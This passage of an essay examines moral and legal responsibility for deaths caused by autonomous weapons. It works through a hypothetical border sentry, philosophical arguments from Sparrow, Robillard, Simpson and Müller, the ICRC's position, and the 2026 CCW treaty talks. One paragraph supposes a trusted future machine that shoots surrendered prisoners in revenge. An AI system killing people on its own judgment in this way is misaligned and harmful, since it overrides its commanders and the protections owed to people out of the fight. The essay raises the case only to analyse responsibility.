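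The commanding officer looks like a better candidate. Armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target, because the officer accepted that risk by ordering the fire. Sparrow granted that the same reasoning would apply to autonomous weapons if they were merely unpredictable. But he was imagining a weapon that chooses its own targets for its own reasons, so its orders influence its actions but don't determine them. He argued that at some point it would become unfair to hold the officer responsible for the weapon's choices.

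Finally, Sparrow ruled out holding the machine responsible, because nobody can punish something that does not suffer. He concluded that using such weapons in war would be unfair either to the people they kill, if nobody answers for the deaths, or to an officer held responsible for something beyond his control.

Requiring a person to approve each shot would avoid the problem, but Sparrow doubted that armies would follow this rule. Combat is getting faster, enemies can jam the link between the weapon and its operator, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Human approval may also mean little if the person relies on a computer to identify the target, as the Patriot's crew did.

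Sparrow thought existing weapons were still like other long-range weapons that can go astray, and he did not claim that they create a responsibility gap. The sentry is simpler than many of the weapons he discussed. The officer who leaves it running is in much the same position as one who keeps shelling a road that he knows surrendering soldiers will use.

### Robillard's dilemma

Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, argues that Sparrow's account is incoherent for *any* machine, because a weapon is either a genuine agent or not, and Sparrow describes it as making genuine decisions without being responsible for them.

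If the weapon is a moral agent, it bears responsibility for what it does in proportion to its autonomy. It may also have rights, so switching it off or making it fight could seriously wrong it. If it is not an agent, the people who built and used it are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known about the harm and could have acted differently. If no rational person could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident and nobody is responsible. Robillard, in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, sees no special moral problem in that case, since soldiers have always died when equipment failed in ways nobody could have expected.

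Robillard regards a weapon that is not an agent as a social institution in physical form. Suppose an office of clerks applied the sentry's rule by hand, one measuring the colour of the jacket, another looking up the threshold and a third pulling a lever. If they killed a man who was surrendering, we would ask who designed the procedure and why everyone went along with it. Robillard thinks it makes no moral difference that the procedure runs on a computer.

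Robillard also thinks talk of a gap is dangerous, because it encourages engineers and officers to see the weapon's behaviour as unconnected to their own decisions. After a wrongful death, they should examine what they did so that it doesn't happen again.

The dilemma works well for the sentry. The sentry is not an agent in the relevant sense, and its killing of a surrendering man was not an accident, because the people who fielded the sentry could foresee the killing. Those people are therefore responsible for it.

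### Can a machine break the chain without being blameable?

The dilemma is weaker as a claim about every possible machine, because children and animals fall between its two cases. A ten-year-old makes real decisions but is not fully responsible for them, and people generally see no contradiction in this.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the example of James Bulger, a toddler whom two ten-year-old boys abducted and murdered in England in 1993. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen anything of the kind, then nobody was *fully* morally responsible for the death. On Robillard's view that responsibility is proportional to autonomy, the boys might have half the responsibility of an adult, but nothing guarantees that somebody else has the other half. The total responsibility for a death can range from none, when lightning kills someone, to full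 responsibility for each of two robbers who plan a killing together.

But Simpson and Müller deny that weapons could fall into this gap. They point to the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and made them fight. The children who killed were not fully responsible, but this does not excuse the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and his lieutenants, who armed them. They would be to blame even if Kony had not wanted atrocities. It is negligent to give children tools that take skill and moral competence to use, even for a legitimate task, just as it is negligent to hand a learner driver the keys and stay at home. Kony differs from the parents in the Bulger case mainly because of what he did and what he could expect, rather than because of how much agency the children had.

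On this view, officers who deploy a half-autonomous machine are responsible for the results, because they armed something they knew was not competent. Sparrow's best reply would be a case in which the officers had every reason to think the machine was competent. Imagine a future machine that has guarded prisoners faultlessly for ten years and then shoots a column of them in revenge for the loss of other robots. Its commander was not negligent. Robillard would have to call the deaths an accident, but that is a strange word for them, since the machine knew the men had surrendered and aimed at them. If a trusted soldier with the same record had done it, the commander would be equally innocent, but the soldier would be guilty. If the machine is too limited to be guilty, then nobody is, although we would expect someone to be.

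So a system could, in principle, be enough of an agent to break the chain of human responsibility but not enough of one to be blamed. Using such machines would not necessarily be wrong by Sparrow's own standard. His allowance for isolated accidents would seem to cover these killings if they were rare, and if they were common, commanders would learn to expect them and would be responsible for sending the machines out anyway. Sparrow could answer that such a commander is responsible only for taking a risk, which is less than being responsible for a massacre. That is true, and the families of the dead might well feel that it was not enough. But responsibility is limited in the same way when armies recruit young men, a few of whom will predictably murder someone.

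A reader who commented on Robillard's post worried that even if someone is always responsible in principle, it may be impossible in practice to find out who, or how much, when many people each contributed a little. Someone can also be morally responsible without being criminally liable. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime, so an officer who knew that the sentry would go on shooting men who surrendered might be guilty. An officer who never bothered to find out would be badly at fault morally, but might not have committed a crime that the court could try.

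### How much failure is tolerable?

Simpson and Müller think the real question is how much risk an army may impose on people, and they take their answer from engineering.

A bridge has to meet a standard of reliability, called its tolerance level. The standard might specify that it must last 100 years and carry vehicles of up to five tons. If somebody drives a seven-ton lorry across and the bridge collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector as well. But suppose the bridge falls because of rain so heavy that it comes once in 300 years. The money needed to build a bridge that could withstand such rain would have been better spent elsewhere, so perhaps nobody is to blame for the deaths.

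For some products, one failure doesn't show whether the product meets its standard. If the standard for an anti-malarial drug is that no more than one patient in 1,000 should hallucinate, one man's hallucinations don't show whether the drug meets it, and someone has to count the cases among everyone who took it. The company may owe the man compensation even if it was right to sell the drug. Similarly, if a weapon killed one farmer, that death alone would not show whether the weapon met its standard, though his family might still be owed something.

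Under this scheme, public authorities must set the standard for a weapon and test for it, engineers must build to it, and commanders must keep within the conditions of use. Anyone who fails is to blame for the deaths that result. If everyone does their part, a weapon might still kill, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, and nobody would be to blame for that person's death. Simpson and Müller accept this "blameworthiness gap". In their view, the dead person's right not to be attacked was infringed but not violated, a distinction they take from Judith Jarvis Thomson. A worker's right is likewise infringed but not violated when someone permissibly diverts a runaway train onto the worker's side track to save five others.

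They require that the weapon expose the enemy's civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and that this risk be as low as is technologically feasible.

The main objection is that this is unfair. An army that sends robots protects its own soldiers, while foreign civilians, who never consented, face a new danger. Simpson and Müller answer with a calculation partly taken from the philosopher James Lenman. In their example, twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, and a government can choose among several policies.

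| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Shift the risk | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Remove half the people's risk and halve the rest | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Shifting the risk saves 29 lives, but it is objectionable because a million people end up five times worse off than if the government had done nothing. The last policy is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller argue that a sufficiently accurate robot would be like this policy. The army's own soldiers would face no risk, and the enemy's civilians would face less than before. They say it would be perverse to refuse a benefit to both groups because one gains more.

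The sentry fails Simpson and Müller's test. In the village it flags more civilians than soldiers, and a human guard would surely do better. On the fenced strip it flags one civilian for every 475 soldiers, which might satisfy the first condition if the human guards there were careless enough. But it fails the second condition, because engineers could add a surrender detector and have not done so. Simpson and Müller write mainly about non-combatants, but a soldier who has surrendered has as good a claim not to be shot as a farmer does, so any sensible standard would have to count him too.

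Simpson and Müller's first condition also depends on what the army would have done without robots. It makes sense if robot sentries replace human guards. But if sentries are cheap enough to line hundreds of miles of border that nobody would otherwise have guarded, they put farmers who faced no guns before at risk, which makes those farmers worse off. Simpson and Müller also worry that such weapons may make it too easy to go to war. They do not claim that their conditions settle whether an army may use robots, and they favour regulating the weapons over banning them.

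### Can people take responsibility for what they did not control?

When a man dies and no one is to blame, his family still has questions. Several philosophers have argued that people can owe something for harms that were not their fault.

Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *Moral Luck* (1976). A lorry driver, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Other people will try to comfort him by telling him, correctly, that he could not have avoided it. But they would think less of him if he accepted this too readily and felt no worse than a bystander. Susan Wolf later argued that accepting responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even beyond what was strictly one's fault, is a virtue without a name. An officer who learned that a thoroughly tested weapon had killed a farmer, and merely noted that it was performing within its tolerance, would lack this virtue.

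*Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, proposes that a person of sufficiently high military rank agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even without any causal link to the particular act. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility and see it as part of what a person accepts in return for a prestigious office. Politicians sometimes take responsibility in this way. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, resigned, although an inquiry later concluded that the government was not to blame for the invasion.

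Having an officer volunteer to take responsibility for the robot's killings would meet some of Sparrow's demands. The farmer's family could face someone who owed them an explanation and compensation. It would also weaken his complaint that it is unfair to hold an officer responsible for what the officer could not control, because the officer would have agreed to it. But a promise cannot make someone guilty. If I sign a paper accepting responsibility for any murder in my street, I may have to pay for the funerals, but a court that jailed me for murder would be punishing an innocent person. People can agree to take on duties, such as investigating the death, explaining it, paying for it and giving up their post.

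The agreement may do more good before a death than after it, because a general who will have to answer for everyone the sentry shoots has a strong reason to ask what it does when people put their hands up. Simpson and Müller argue similarly that, even if morality tolerates some failures, holding owners legally liable for *every* failure might give them enough incentive to prevent many unjust deaths.

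The army might also use a general who is willing to take the blame to end the inquiry early. If the general resigns within a week, the designer and the officials who approved the sentry may never have to explain themselves.

### Who bears the legal duties?

The answer is firmer in the law of war than in moral philosophy. In the March 2026 version of its position paper, the ICRC says the decision to launch an autonomous weapon and carry out the attack "is always made by a human". It is responding to some supporters of these weapons who describe them as making decisions. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but people have to determine whether an attack is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgment.

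The weapon may fire months after anybody last thought about it. The ICRC deals with this by treating each engagement of a person or object as an attack that began when a human activated the weapon. On this view, an officer who switches on a robot sentry in March has already begun the attack on a man who walks up to the border in June. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack starts, but it cites as a precedent the treaty rules on mines, some of which apply from when somebody lays the mine rather than when somebody steps on it.

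This is why the officer must be sure in advance that every possible strike will be lawful, allowing for any change the officer could reasonably foresee. To do that, the officer must understand the sensors and the target profile, how darkness and weather affect them, and how the weapon reacts when an enemy tries to deceive it. The ICRC considers that activating a weapon without knowing what else might set it off is itself an indiscriminate attack. It thinks people can meet such a duty only if the targets, the area and the time are strictly limited.

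The ICRC holds that a human always decides, but that this human does not choose, and probably won't know, whom the weapon will strike. These claims are consistent because the officer decides to activate a weapon that will kill whoever matches the profile, and the law treats that as a decision to attack each of them. This decision involves much less thought than the guard's, because the officer never considers the particular man. The ICRC's answer settles who has the legal duty, but it doesn't make up for nobody having thought about him. The paper also does not cover how courts should hold users to account when they get it wrong.

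Wood starts from a similar premise but reaches a more permissive conclusion. Wood argues that the rule of distinction binds fighters, not their equipment. A rifle cannot tell a soldier from a farmer either, and nobody thinks rifles break the law. If the sentry shoots a hunter in a surplus jacket, the machine has not broken the rule, but the commander may have broken it by stationing the sentry beside a village.

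The ICRC and Wood agree on more than their opposite views of a ban suggest. Neither thinks that a weapon can have legal duties, so neither allows people to hand their own duties over to one. Both expect users to know what their weapons cannot do, and neither accepts a machine's limitations as an excuse. They disagree about whether commanders can ever meet their legal duties when the targets are people. The ICRC can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they could, while Wood thinks it depends on the machine and the place. This disagreement is largely about the facts of combat and the quality of the machines, so better evidence could narrow it. It matters little in the case of the sentry, which cannot recognise people who are out of the fight. On either view, an officer who left it running for months would struggle to meet those duties.

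### Where the rules stand

Governments disagree about whether these existing duties are enough. The question came up in Geneva in November 2026 at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 states parties. The convention has separate protocols for some kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers, and many states wanted a new one on autonomous weapons.

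Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted a plan for negotiating an AI weapons treaty. They proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The plan left out what the protocol should prohibit. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

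The United States preferred guidelines to binding rules, arguing that international law already provides a framework for warfare. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the US had proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Russia had not announced its position before the conference, though it had resisted binding proposals in the past. During the week it raised procedural objections and, as Jurist reports, argued that humanitarian law already governs the technology. Britain, Germany and France wanted to start negotiating and leave the legal status of the result open.

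The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the campaign's worldwide count was 130 countries in favour and only about a dozen against. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

The agreement reached early on Saturday 21 November was close to what Britain, Germany and France had suggested. The Group of Governmental Experts, which produced the draft definition of an autonomous weapon, has until the end of 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots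 agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it an achievement but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately.

The American and Russian argument has some force, because the law already holds the officer at the border responsible for the sentry's shots. But a general duty leaves each army to judge whether its own weapon is good enough for the place it has chosen to use it. A treaty could remove that judgement by banning the weapon. In the week of the conference, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Under such a ban, the designer could not lawfully have offered the army a weapon triggered by a jacket, and the officer would not have had one to switch on. Until states agree on a ban,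 the officials who review each new weapon are the last people outside the chain of command who can refuse it.
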